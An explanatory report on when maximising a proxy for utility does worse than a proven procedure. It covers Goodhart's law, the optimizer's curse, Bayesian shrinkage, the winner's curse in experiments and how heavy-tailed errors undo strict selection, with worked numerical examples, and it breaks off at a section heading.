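# When maximising a proxy for utility yields less than following a proven procedure

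## True value, proxy and proven procedure

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options, given its beliefs and values. The agent is usually a person, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) allows any entity that can deliberate and act. In the simplest version, the agent gives each option a number that covers everything it cares about, then chooses the option with the highest number. Few real agents have such a number. A central bank that wants low inflation in two years watches the money supply today, and a school that wants educated adults looks at exam marks. People who choose by such a proxy may get more of what they want, or they may get less than if they had kept to a routine that already worked.

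Some notation makes the comparison exact. Every option a has a true value V(a), which is what the agent, or the principal for whom the agent acts, ultimately cares about. It also has a proxy value U(a), the measure that the agent maximises instead. One option, p, is the proven procedure: a rule, habit or policy whose true value people have observed under the conditions in which they will use it. Let m be the option with the highest U, and a* the option with the highest V. An agent who picks m can then fall short in three senses:

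- Disappointment = U(m) − V(m), the proxy's figure for the chosen option minus what the option is worth.
- Regret = V(a*) − V(m), the shortfall from the best option available.
- Loss against the procedure = V(p) − V(m), the shortfall from what the agent could have had by doing the usual thing.

A case with three options shows all of them at once.

| Option | True value V | Proxy U |
|---|---|---|
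| Proven procedure | 8 | 6 |
| A | 9 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 10 |

An agent who maximises U picks B. Disappointment is 10 − 3 = 7, regret is 9 − 3 = 6, and the loss against the procedure is 8 − 3 = 5. Drawing an option at random would have yielded 6.67 on average, more than twice B's true value. The proxy is still useful here, since it correctly ranks A above the procedure. The failure comes entirely from B's inflated score, and maximising is a very effective way of finding that option.

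Regret exceeds the loss by 1 because the procedure falls 1 short of the best option. Regret cannot be negative, though the other two quantities can, and small changes to the example make all three differ.

| Change to the example | Agent picks | Disappointment | Regret | Loss against the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Subtract 7 from every proxy score | B | 0 | 6 | 5 |
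| Raise A's proxy score to 20 | A | 11 | 0 | −1 |
| Remove B; add C with V = 12, U = 5 | A | −2 | 3 | −1 |

In the second row, the agent gets the 3 that the proxy indicated but is still 5 worse off than with the procedure. In the third, the agent finds the best option even though the proxy is wildly wrong about A. So whether the agent is disappointed is poor evidence of whether it chose well. Disappointment also has a systematic source of its own, the optimizer's curse, which arises whenever someone picks the highest of several noisy estimates. Calculating regret requires the true value of options the agent never tried, whereas calculating the loss against the procedure requires only the procedure's record and the result of the choice.

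In the first example, the agent knows from experience that the procedure yields 8, but its proxy score is only 6. The proxy is therefore off by 2 on the one option where anybody can check it, which should lower confidence in B's proxy score of 10. The agent could easily compare that 10 with the procedure's 8 and conclude that B is better by 2, but this would be a mistake because the 8 is a true value and the 10 is a proxy score.

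### Expected utility and changes of scale

When an act can lead to several outcomes, the standard way to give it a single value is expected utility. Write u(o) for the utility of an outcome o, a number for how good or how preferred it is. The expected utility of an act weights each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × u(o)

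The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

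Dividing every utility by ten makes taking the umbrella worth 0.5 and leaving it 0.4, so taking it is still better. Adding 100 to the original utilities gives 105 and 104, which leads to the same choice. In general, replacing u with k·u + c, where k is positive, changes every act's expected utility to k·EU(a) + c, because the probabilities sum to one. This multiplies the gaps between acts by k, so none of them changes sign. An agent who maximises a tenth of its utility function therefore behaves the same as one who maximises the whole of it.

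Keeping the outcomes in the right order is not enough, because averaging also uses the sizes of the gaps between them. The same entry gives the walker a second set of utilities, with 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. The order is the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The gap between dry and free and dry and encumbered is equal to the gap between dry and encumbered and wet in the first set, but twice as large in the second.

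A scaled-down utility function does harm only if the reduction changes which act ranks highest. Leaving things out can do this, but changing the units never does. The rows below use the walker's original utilities and vary the chance of rain.

| What the reduced utility drops | Chance of rain | Full value: take / leave | Reduced value: take / leave | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good: the nuisance of carrying | 0.2 | 5 / 8 | 10 / 8 | 3 |
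| A state of the world: rain | 0.6 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 10 | 1 |
| A later period: a cold after a soaking, worth −5 | 0.4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 6 | 1 |
| Precision: acts valued in whole numbers | 0.54 | 5 / 4.6 | 5 / 5 | 0.4, if the tie falls to leaving |

Each omission is harmless at some other chance of rain. For example, at 0.6, a walker who ignores the nuisance of carrying the umbrella values taking it at 10 and leaving it at 4, so he takes it, which is the right choice. How much utility an omission loses depends on how close the acts are in true value and whether the missing item counts for or against the better act.

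### When maximising cannot lose

Suppose that an agent computes expected utility correctly, leaves nothing out, and has the proven procedure p among its options. If it chooses the option with the highest expected utility, then by its own probabilities it cannot do worse in expectation than the procedure, because the maximum over all options is at least as large as the value of any one of them, so max EU(a) ≥ EU(p). When the procedure is the best option, the agent follows it.

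The result is close to trivial, but it is useful for sorting cases, because whenever maximising yields less on average than following a procedure, at least one of the conditions must have failed.

Maximising expected utility by one's own probabilities can yield less than following a habit when those probabilities are wrong. For example, say that going without an umbrella has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, and carrying one has a utility of 5. In a town where it rains on 80% of days, a walker who puts the chance of rain at 40% leaves the umbrella at home, expecting 6 but getting 2 on average. A neighbour who carries an umbrella out of habit gets 5.

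Another condition is that calculating takes no time or effort. In the three-option example, a flawless calculation finds A, which is worth 1 more than the procedure. If the time and effort spent calculating are worth more than 1, the agent would have done better to follow the procedure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to think that the difficulty is permanent. An agent that is part of the world it acts on is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The full calculation is therefore often impossible, however much time and effort the agent spends.

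The guarantee also assumes that nobody predicts the agent's choice or reacts to it. The standard counterexample is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A predictor who is right nine times in ten lets a chooser take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. She has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that the chooser would take both. The contents are fixed by the time of the choice, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are. Causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, therefore recommends taking both. But if the predictor is equally reliable about either kind of chooser, people with a settled habit of taking one box average $900,000, and people who take both average $101,000. A causal decision theorist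 can still say, correctly, that nobody standing in front of the boxes gains by leaving the $1,000. The guarantee therefore covers the single act but not the habit, and much of the case for following rules over calculating each time starts from that difference or from the effort of calculating.

All of this assumes that one number can express what the agent cares about, which philosophers also dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Comparing U and V assumes that the agent has some answer to these.

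### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the best-known remark about proxies, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that each country chose the monetary aggregate that had until then shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen.

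At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year. By his own account, the conclusion was a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The entry still gives two explanations for it. One is that people affected by a target change their behaviour to meet it, which is the core of the Lucas critique. The other is that the authorities want to show that they have hit the target, and may ignore manipulation of the figures.

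Part of the pattern needs neither explanation. If a bank picks the most stable of several relationships, luck has probably helped that relationship's past record, so its stability is likely to decline somewhat. This selection effect can explain why the chosen relationship loses more stability than the others, but it would not by itself make that relationship less stable than the ones the bank passed over.

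The best-known wording came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities, reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both sentences concern the quality of the measure, and neither settles whether a person who uses it ends up worse off than with the old procedure. In the example above, when A's proxy score rises to 20, U becomes a worse measure but the choice improves.

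In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. Regressional failure comes from noise. If the proxy is the goal plus a random error, the options with the highest scores tend to have large errors. Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches options for which the old relationship no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Causal failure occurs when the agent's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when someone uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Adversarial failure requires another party with different goals, such as the breeders in colonial India who, in a story that may be legend, raised cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

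It is debatable how much of this belongs under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the regressional kind does not resemble anything the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussion. The objection about the regressional kind has some force, because in their simple model of it the options that pass a high cut-off on the proxy still have a higher expected true value than the rest, so the agent is better off, though disappointed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes conditions for a worse outcome, in which further optimisation of the proxy lowers the true value.

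### What makes a procedure proven

The monetary aggregates of the early 1970s had good records, but targeting them was not a proven procedure. The records showed how an aggregate had moved with incomes while nobody was trying to control it. They didn't show what happened to inflation when a central bank held the aggregate to a target.

A proven procedure has a record of the true value it produced when people used it. That record already reflects the procedure's effects on its surroundings, other people's responses to it, and the resources needed to carry it out. A proxy with an equally long history lacks this advantage if people have only observed its correlation with true value, because the correlation doesn't include the effects of acting on the proxy. The procedure's record must also be of true value itself. If exam marks are the proxy, a teaching method with twenty years of high marks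 is proven as a way to produce marks, but its true value has not been established.

The length of the procedure's track record also matters. Suppose that the procedure's 8 is an average over 25 uses, and that single results vary with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average is then 5/√25 = 1, so we can be confident that the procedure is better than an option worth 3, but we can't tell whether it is better than one worth 9. With four uses the standard error is 2.5, and even the gap between 8 and 3 is only two standard errors.

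A change in conditions can alter what a proven procedure yields, or how that yield compares with the alternatives. A walker who never carries an umbrella, and has averaged 8 in a town where it rains one day in five, will average 4 after moving to a town where it rains three days in five. Before relying on the record, this walker needs to know whether the new town resembles the old one. A walker who always carries an umbrella gets 5 in either town, so that record stays accurate. But this walker still needs to know what the alternatives yield, because never carrying an umbrella would yield 3 more in the drier town.

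Finally, how a procedure was chosen affects how far its record can be trusted. If someone tried fifty routines for a month each and kept the one with the best results, its average is probably too high, because picking the highest of fifty noisy estimates favours those that err upwards.

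## Estimation error: when the highest estimate is a worse choice

The optimizer's curse is that a decision maker who takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and worked out its size in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It arises even if the errors in the estimates are unbiased, meaning that for any given option they average zero.

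In the notation used so far, the proxy U(a) is now an estimate of V(a). *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Since m has the highest estimate, U(m) ≥ U(a*), and since a* is the best option, V(a*) ≥ V(m). Together these give

U(m) − V(m) ≥ U(a*) − V(a*)

The left side is the disappointment, and the right side is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero. The average disappointment is therefore at least zero, and it is positive unless the best option is certain to have the highest estimate. The proof holds whatever the distribution of the errors, and whether or not they are independent.

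In the simplest case, three options all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Regret is zero because no option was better. With thirty options, the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

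Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with equally spaced true values. An error in the simulation made most of the published disappointment figures too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new ones. The regret column below comes from a separate calculation for the same set-up.

| Step between true values | Disappointment as published | Disappointment corrected | Chance of picking the best | Regret |
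|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

With a step of 2, the corrected disappointment is about four times the published figure. Disappointment falls steadily as the options move apart, but regret rises before it falls. This is because mistakes are common when the options are nearly equal but lose little utility, and as the gap widens, each mistake loses more but mistakes become rare.

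The name "curse" can therefore be misleading. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, but is too optimistic about what they will yield. The choice itself may also suffer, depending on what the agent is comparing.

### Shrinkage, and when it changes the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the option's value before anyone has estimated it. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that the errors are normal with variance σ². Given an estimate U, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of V proportional to

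exp(−(V − μ)²/2τ² − (U − V)²/2σ²)

This is again a normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (V − μ)/τ² = (U − V)/σ². Solving for V gives the posterior mean:

μ + s × (U − μ), where s = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage factor s is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. If the estimates are exact, s is 1 and the agent can use them without adjustment. If they are almost pure noise, s is close to 0 and the agent should expect roughly μ whatever the estimate.

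An agent who chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, and uses that mean as the forecast, has an expected disappointment of zero. No other way of choosing from the same estimates does better on average. Both results hold because the posterior mean is the expected true value given the estimates, which requires the prior to be right.

When every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage adjusts all the estimates by the same formula and doesn't change their order. A manager who must fund one of ten equally uncertain projects should fund the one with the highest estimate, but plan for a lower return than estimated.

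When some estimates are noisier than others, the option with the highest estimate can be worse than one with a lower estimate. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is labelled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The label on each of the other nine is the number of coins inside, plus the roll of one 20-sided die, minus the roll of another. These labels range from 36 to 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins, so choosing the box labelled 60 yields five fewer coins than choosing the accurately labelled one.

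An agent could have avoided that box using only the labels. The difference between two such dice has a variance of 66.5, and the sample variance of the nine labels is 71.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. That makes s about 0.07. The nine labels average 48.6, so the estimate of 60 shrinks to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4. This is just below the exact 50, so the agent would take the 50 and gain 5 coins. The margin is narrow, though, and nine labels are too few to estimate a variance well.

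### A known default against ten uncertain options

Suppose an agent's default is a proven procedure known to be worth exactly 1. The agent also has ten alternatives, whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its estimates of those values have errors with a standard deviation of 3.

The estimates then have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × 3.16, or about 4.9. The shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the option with the highest estimate is worth only about 0.49 on average. An agent who takes it gets about 4.4 less than the estimate and 0.51 less than the default would have given, on average.

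The estimates are unbiased, and they do contain information, since an alternative picked at random would be worth 0 on average. The mistake is to compare a noisy 4.9 with a known 1. An agent who makes it will abandon the default whenever any of the ten estimates exceeds 1, which happens about 99% of the time. A Bayesian multiplies each estimate by 0.1 first, so she leaves the default only if an estimate exceeds 10. This happens less than 1% of the time. (The constant factor depends on normal errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme estimate can deserve even less trust than a moderate one.)

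The best of the ten alternatives is worth 1.54 on average, more than the default's 1, but the agent can't tell which one it is. If the estimation error has standard deviation σ, the alternative with the highest estimate is worth 1.54/√(1 + σ²) on average, which exceeds 1 when σ is below about 1.17. Averaging seven independent estimates of each alternative would reduce σ from 3 to 1.13. So if further estimates are easy to get, the agent should collect them before deciding. If not, she does better with the default.

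### Taking expected-value estimates literally

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, made a similar argument about donations. He objected to ranking charities by an explicit formula with rough guesses as inputs while ignoring how reliable the result is. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that he did not directly mention the optimizer's curse, but his remedy is also shrinkage.

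His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate used a formula with the same effect. It gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average rating, which was 3.66 at the time. Under this formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

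For charities, Karnofsky assumes a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Putting τ² = 1 and σ² = X² into the shrinkage formula gives a posterior mean of X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes 0.099, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001.

Above 1, then, bigger claims count for less. Karnofsky uses this to answer Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. A common response is to assume a 99.99% chance that the stranger's claim is worthless, and so multiply its stated value by 0.0001. A claim of one million would still be worth 100 after that discount, but only about 0.000001 under Karnofsky's formula.

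I think the mugging result is less secure than the restaurant one, because it only holds if the error grows in proportion to the claim and the prior makes enormous values practically impossible.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, a group that recommends charities, replied in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is correct for the mugger's case. Under a prior with fatter tails, a huge claim can be discounted much less.

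Ord's main reply was that the post conflates two questions: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate expected values. He agreed that donors should adjust raw estimates, but did not see this as an objection to maximising. The ten-option example supports him, because the Bayesian who keeps the default is also maximising expected value and differs from the naive maximiser only in how she calculates it.

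Karnofsky's claim is partly practical, though. He thinks people can rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula, because a formal prior includes only what they can name and justify, while intuition draws on much more. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, defended this reading in the comments, arguing that expected value can be the right goal even when writing down probabilities and payoffs is a poor way to pursue it. Karnofsky concedes that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily.

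Better Bayesian calculation is therefore the right answer in principle, but whether a person's explicit calculation beats their judgement is an empirical question. Karnofsky reports that the more GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. If that is typical, the estimates are biased as well as noisy, and a formula that assumes unbiased errors will shrink them too little. GiveWell's working rule was to prefer charities with strong evidence and reasonably high estimates over those with weaker evidence and very high estimates. This rule has much the same effect as shrinkage, without requiring a value for s.

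### Where the prior comes from

BeerAdvocate could use the average rating of all its beers as the prior mean, but Karnofsky points out that a donor has no such obvious choice. The prior for a deworming charity might come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from charities in general, and nobody has reliable averages for any of these groups.

He also says it's unclear what could justify ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred. The normal model gives a way to choose the number. If single reviews of a beer have variance σ², the average of v reviews has an error variance of σ²/v, and the shrinkage factor becomes v/(v + σ²/τ²). Ten imaginary reviews are therefore right if reviews of the same beer have ten times the variance of the beers' true averages. A site with millions of reviews can estimate both variances, but a donor comparing a few charities cannot.

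David Barry, another commenter, calculated how much the assumed spread matters. He started with an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that this figure was at the edge of the best 5% of such charities. He then modelled the differences between charities with a log-normal distribution and varied its spread.

| Range covered by the middle 95% of charities | Cost per life saved at the median charity |
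|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | $260 |
| Factor of 100 | $670 |
| Factor of 1,000 | $1,700 |
| Factor of 10,000 | $4,500 |

One assumption changes the starting point by a factor of 17. Barry's interpretation was that Giving What We Can believed in the narrowest of these ranges and GiveWell in the widest, and that this explained much of their disagreement. Neither group had endorsed this interpretation.

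A wrong prior can also remove the protection in the ten-option example. Suppose the agent correctly uses s = 0.1 but believes that untried alternatives are worth 1 on average, the same as the default. Her posterior mean for an option is then 1 + 0.1 × (U − 1), which is above 1 whenever the estimate U is above 1. She abandons the default about 99% of the time, exactly like the agent who takes estimates literally. With estimates this noisy, 90% of the weight is on the prior mean, so her decision depends mostly on whether she believes a typical untried option is as good as the default.

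Overestimating the spread does similar damage. An agent who thinks the alternatives have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1 uses s = 0.5 and leaves the default whenever an estimate exceeds 2, which happens about 95% of the time. An agent can also be too sceptical. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the option with the highest estimate would be worth 1.38 on average. An agent who thought the spread of true values was 0.3 would switch only for an estimate above about 3.8, so it would almost always stay with the default and lose 0.38 by doing so.

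One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the options themselves, as with the coin boxes. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. It works best with many comparable options, because the variance of true values is hard to estimate from only a few, and it can shrink the estimate for a truly exceptional option too far. An organisation with a long-standing default can often also use the results of its earlier attempts to improve on it. If most of fifty past changes made things worse, the prior mean for the next one should be below the default's value.

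### Accurate forecasts and good choices

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study what happens when a firm runs a randomised experiment and adopts the treatment with the best average result. Statisticians often call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. The literature uses two definitions of it, and Berman and colleagues connect them to regret with an identity. In this report's notation:

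[U(m) − V(m)] − [U(m) − V(a*)] = V(a*) − V(m)

The first bracket is disappointment, which they call the selective winner's curse. The second, which they call the global winner's curse, is the same estimate minus the true value of the best option. The right side is regret. In the three-option example of the previous section, where B had a proxy score of 10, the figures are 7 − 1 = 6. Lowering the forecast after the choice reduces both brackets by the same amount, so it can't reduce regret.

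Some corrections even increase regret. The best-known is sample splitting, in which the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate in one half of the data and re-estimates its value with the other half. The errors in the second half did not influence the choice, so if the estimates are unbiased, expected disappointment is zero. But regret increases because the analyst chooses with only half the data.

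Berman and colleagues derive the expected regret for two treatments. If the true averages differ by d and the difference between the estimates has a standard error of e, expected regret is d × Φ(−d/e), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a trial might have 100 participants, half in each treatment, with outcomes that have a standard deviation of 1 and true averages that differ by 0.2. Choosing with all the data gives an e of 0.2 and an expected regret of 0.032. Choosing with half the data raises e to 0.28 and expected regret to 0.048. Splitting the data therefore removes an average disappointment of 0.048 but increases expected regret by about 50%.

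Their simulations covered experiments with 20 to 100 participants and differences between treatments of 0 to 1 standard deviation, with 20,000 runs for each setting. No method was best for every purpose. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting, which splits the data, swaps the roles of the halves and averages the two results, gave the least biased forecasts for the chosen treatment. When one treatment was clearly better, the uncorrected average did well on every measure. To minimise regret, they recommend choosing by the full sample's uncorrected averages whenever the treatments differ.

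This does not conflict with the ten-option example. The simulated treatments had equal numbers of participants, so their averages were equally noisy and shrinkage left their order unchanged. A default with a long record has a less noisy average than a new option, so shrinkage can change which one ranks higher. Berman and colleagues also warn that correcting for bias makes an estimate more variable, so a firm may no longer be able to tell whether a challenger beats its current version. Some researchers therefore aim for reliable ranges instead of single forecasts. Andrews and co-authors (2019), for example, developed confidence intervals that remain valid for an option chosen because it had the highest estimate.

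### When splitting the data does not help

Sample splitting works if the second half of the data gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's value. In a simple experiment it does, because the analyst can average the outcomes of people who received the treatment. A policy that assigns different treatments to different people is harder to evaluate, because many of them will have received a different treatment from the one the policy would assign. Analysts often use a statistical model to predict the missing outcomes.

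Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that choosing the option with the highest estimate can fail badly even with unlimited data. In their example, the treatment is a dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 to a peak, then falls linearly back to 0 at the maximum dose. Past doses were random, and the analyst fits a straight line through the origin.

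If the outcome reaches its peak of 10 at a dose of 0.99, the fitted line has a slope of 9.95 and a typical error of only about 0.6 on the historical data. Its highest prediction is 9.95, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0. The old practice of random doses had an average outcome of 5, so switching to the optimised dose lowers the outcome by 5, although the line predicts a gain of almost 5. Splitting the data does not change this, because with unlimited data both halves produce the same line and the same error.

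Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop near the maximum dose is artificial. They argue that similar errors arise more naturally when people differ in many ways, because a model's estimates can be accurate overall but far too high for some combinations of person and treatment. An optimizer will select those combinations. More flexible models don't solve the problem, because analysts regularise them, pulling their predictions towards simpler patterns where data are thin. This adds another bias that an optimizer can exploit.

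A survey of the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 found 55 papers that estimate a model, optimise a decision with it and report the improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate the new policy, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced it. A language model did the first screening from titles and abstracts, so the survey may have missed some papers. It shows only that these papers are exposed to the problem, not that their reported gains are false.

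A simulation suggests how large this error can be. Several countries have used algorithms to match refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and published evaluations have found employment gains of 22–75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated a version of the problem in which no assignment could beat a random one, yet the usual model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. The real programmes may still work, and after seeing the critique, one of the research teams produced new estimates of its gains that do not depend on such a model.

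These model-free estimates generally use inverse probability weighting. The analyst looks only at people whose treatment matches what the new policy would have given them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive that treatment. If the original treatment probabilities are known and the data played no part in choosing the policy, the estimate is unbiased. It can still be very noisy, especially when the new policy differs a lot from the old one.

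### Choosing a policy that a later test can confirm

That noise matters if an organisation will keep its current policy until a test shows that the new one is better. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, therefore propose choosing the policy with that test in mind. Their method calculates the best trade-offs between the expected improvement over the current policy and the expected z-score (the estimated improvement divided by its standard error). The decision maker picks one of these trade-offs, then tests the corresponding policy on data that wasn't used to choose it.

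An example shows why the two goals conflict. A clinic has two groups of 100 patients and currently treats a random half of each. Treating everyone in group A would raise that group's average outcome by 1, and individual outcomes in the group have a standard deviation of 5. In group B, the gain would be 0.5 and the standard deviation is 20. For simplicity, we assume that in each group the average outcome with treatment is as far above zero as the average without treatment is below it.

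| Policy | Expected improvement over all patients | Standard error | Expected z-score | Chance of passing a test at 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 11% |
| Treat all of group A, leave B at random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 52% |

If the clinic adopts a policy only after it passes the test, the more modest policy yields 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.26 on average, and treating everyone yields 0.11 × 0.75 = 0.08. If the clinic would adopt either policy regardless of the result, treating everyone is better.

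Bastani and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the current one, and departs from it most where the expected gain is large and outcomes vary little. Raising the expected improvement above that policy's lowers the z-score. Their analysis assumes that the averages and variances of the outcomes are known when the policy is chosen. In practice they are estimated by a model, whose errors can still lead to a poor choice, but the separate test gives the organisation a chance to detect this before abandoning the current policy.

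## How true value changes as selection on the proxy becomes stricter

In the previous section's ten-option example, taking the highest of ten very noisy estimates still yielded more than picking an alternative at random, and taking the highest of twenty would have yielded slightly more still. This steady improvement depends on the errors being normally distributed. With other kinds of error, stricter selection on the proxy eventually stops helping, or even undoes the gains from milder selection.

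El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang work out several cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They consider a large pool of options whose proxy scores equal the true value plus an error, U = V + X, where X is independent of V. An agent ranks the pool by U and keeps only the top fraction α, so a smaller α means stronger selection pressure. If ε² is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true values, the correlation between U and V across the whole pool is

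ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²)

They then look at the correlation among the options the agent keeps. If it is about zero, a higher score within that group no longer indicates a better option, so further selection is more or less useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart. If the correlation is negative, further selection is harmful, which they call strong Goodhart. Both terms compare strict selection with milder selection, so an agent in the strong case may still be far better off than one who chooses at random.

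*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reserves "strong" for cases where true value falls to its minimum, and uses "weak" whenever true value stays below some level short of its maximum. Some results called strong in 2024 are only weak by these later definitions.

### Three kinds of error with the same correlation

Suppose the true values in a pool are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an option picked at random is worth 0.5 on average. Three proxies have errors with the same variance, 0.0075, so each has a correlation of 0.96 with true value. The first has normal errors. The second has exponential errors, which become rarer by a constant factor with each step up in size. The third has power-law errors, where the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x³, so very large errors are much more common than under the other two. The table gives the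 average true value of the options the agent keeps.

| Options kept | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 30% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Top 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The three proxies yield almost the same true value until selection becomes stricter than the top 10%. Someone who had tested them only on mild selection, or had only calculated their correlations, would have no reason to prefer one over another. With stricter selection, true value approaches its maximum if the errors are normal and levels off if they are exponential. If the errors follow a power law, true value peaks at 0.92 at about the top 8% and then falls.

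The reason lies in what an option needs to pass a cut-off t. An option worth v passes if its error is at least t − v, so the advantage of an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 is the ratio

P(X ≥ t − 1) / P(X ≥ t)

With normal errors, this ratio grows without limit as the cut-off rises. With these exponential errors, it is about 100,000 at every cut-off above 1, so raising the cut-off removes the same fraction of good and bad options. With the power-law errors, the ratio is t³/(t − 1)³, which is 8 at a cut-off of 2 but only 1.37 at a cut-off of 10. At a cut-off of 10, almost every option that passes does so because of an enormous error, and an extra unit of true value hardly affects its chance of passing.

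Power-law errors can also make the correlation negative. With these errors, an error that exceeds x averages 1.5x. At a cut-off of 2, a worthless option needs an error of at least 2 to pass, so the worthless options that pass have an average score of 3. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 1, so those that pass have an average error of 1.5 and an average score of 2.5. The good options are still eight times as likely to pass, but among the options that pass, the worthless ones score higher on average, and raising the cut-off removes a larger share of the good ones.

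### How strictly to select

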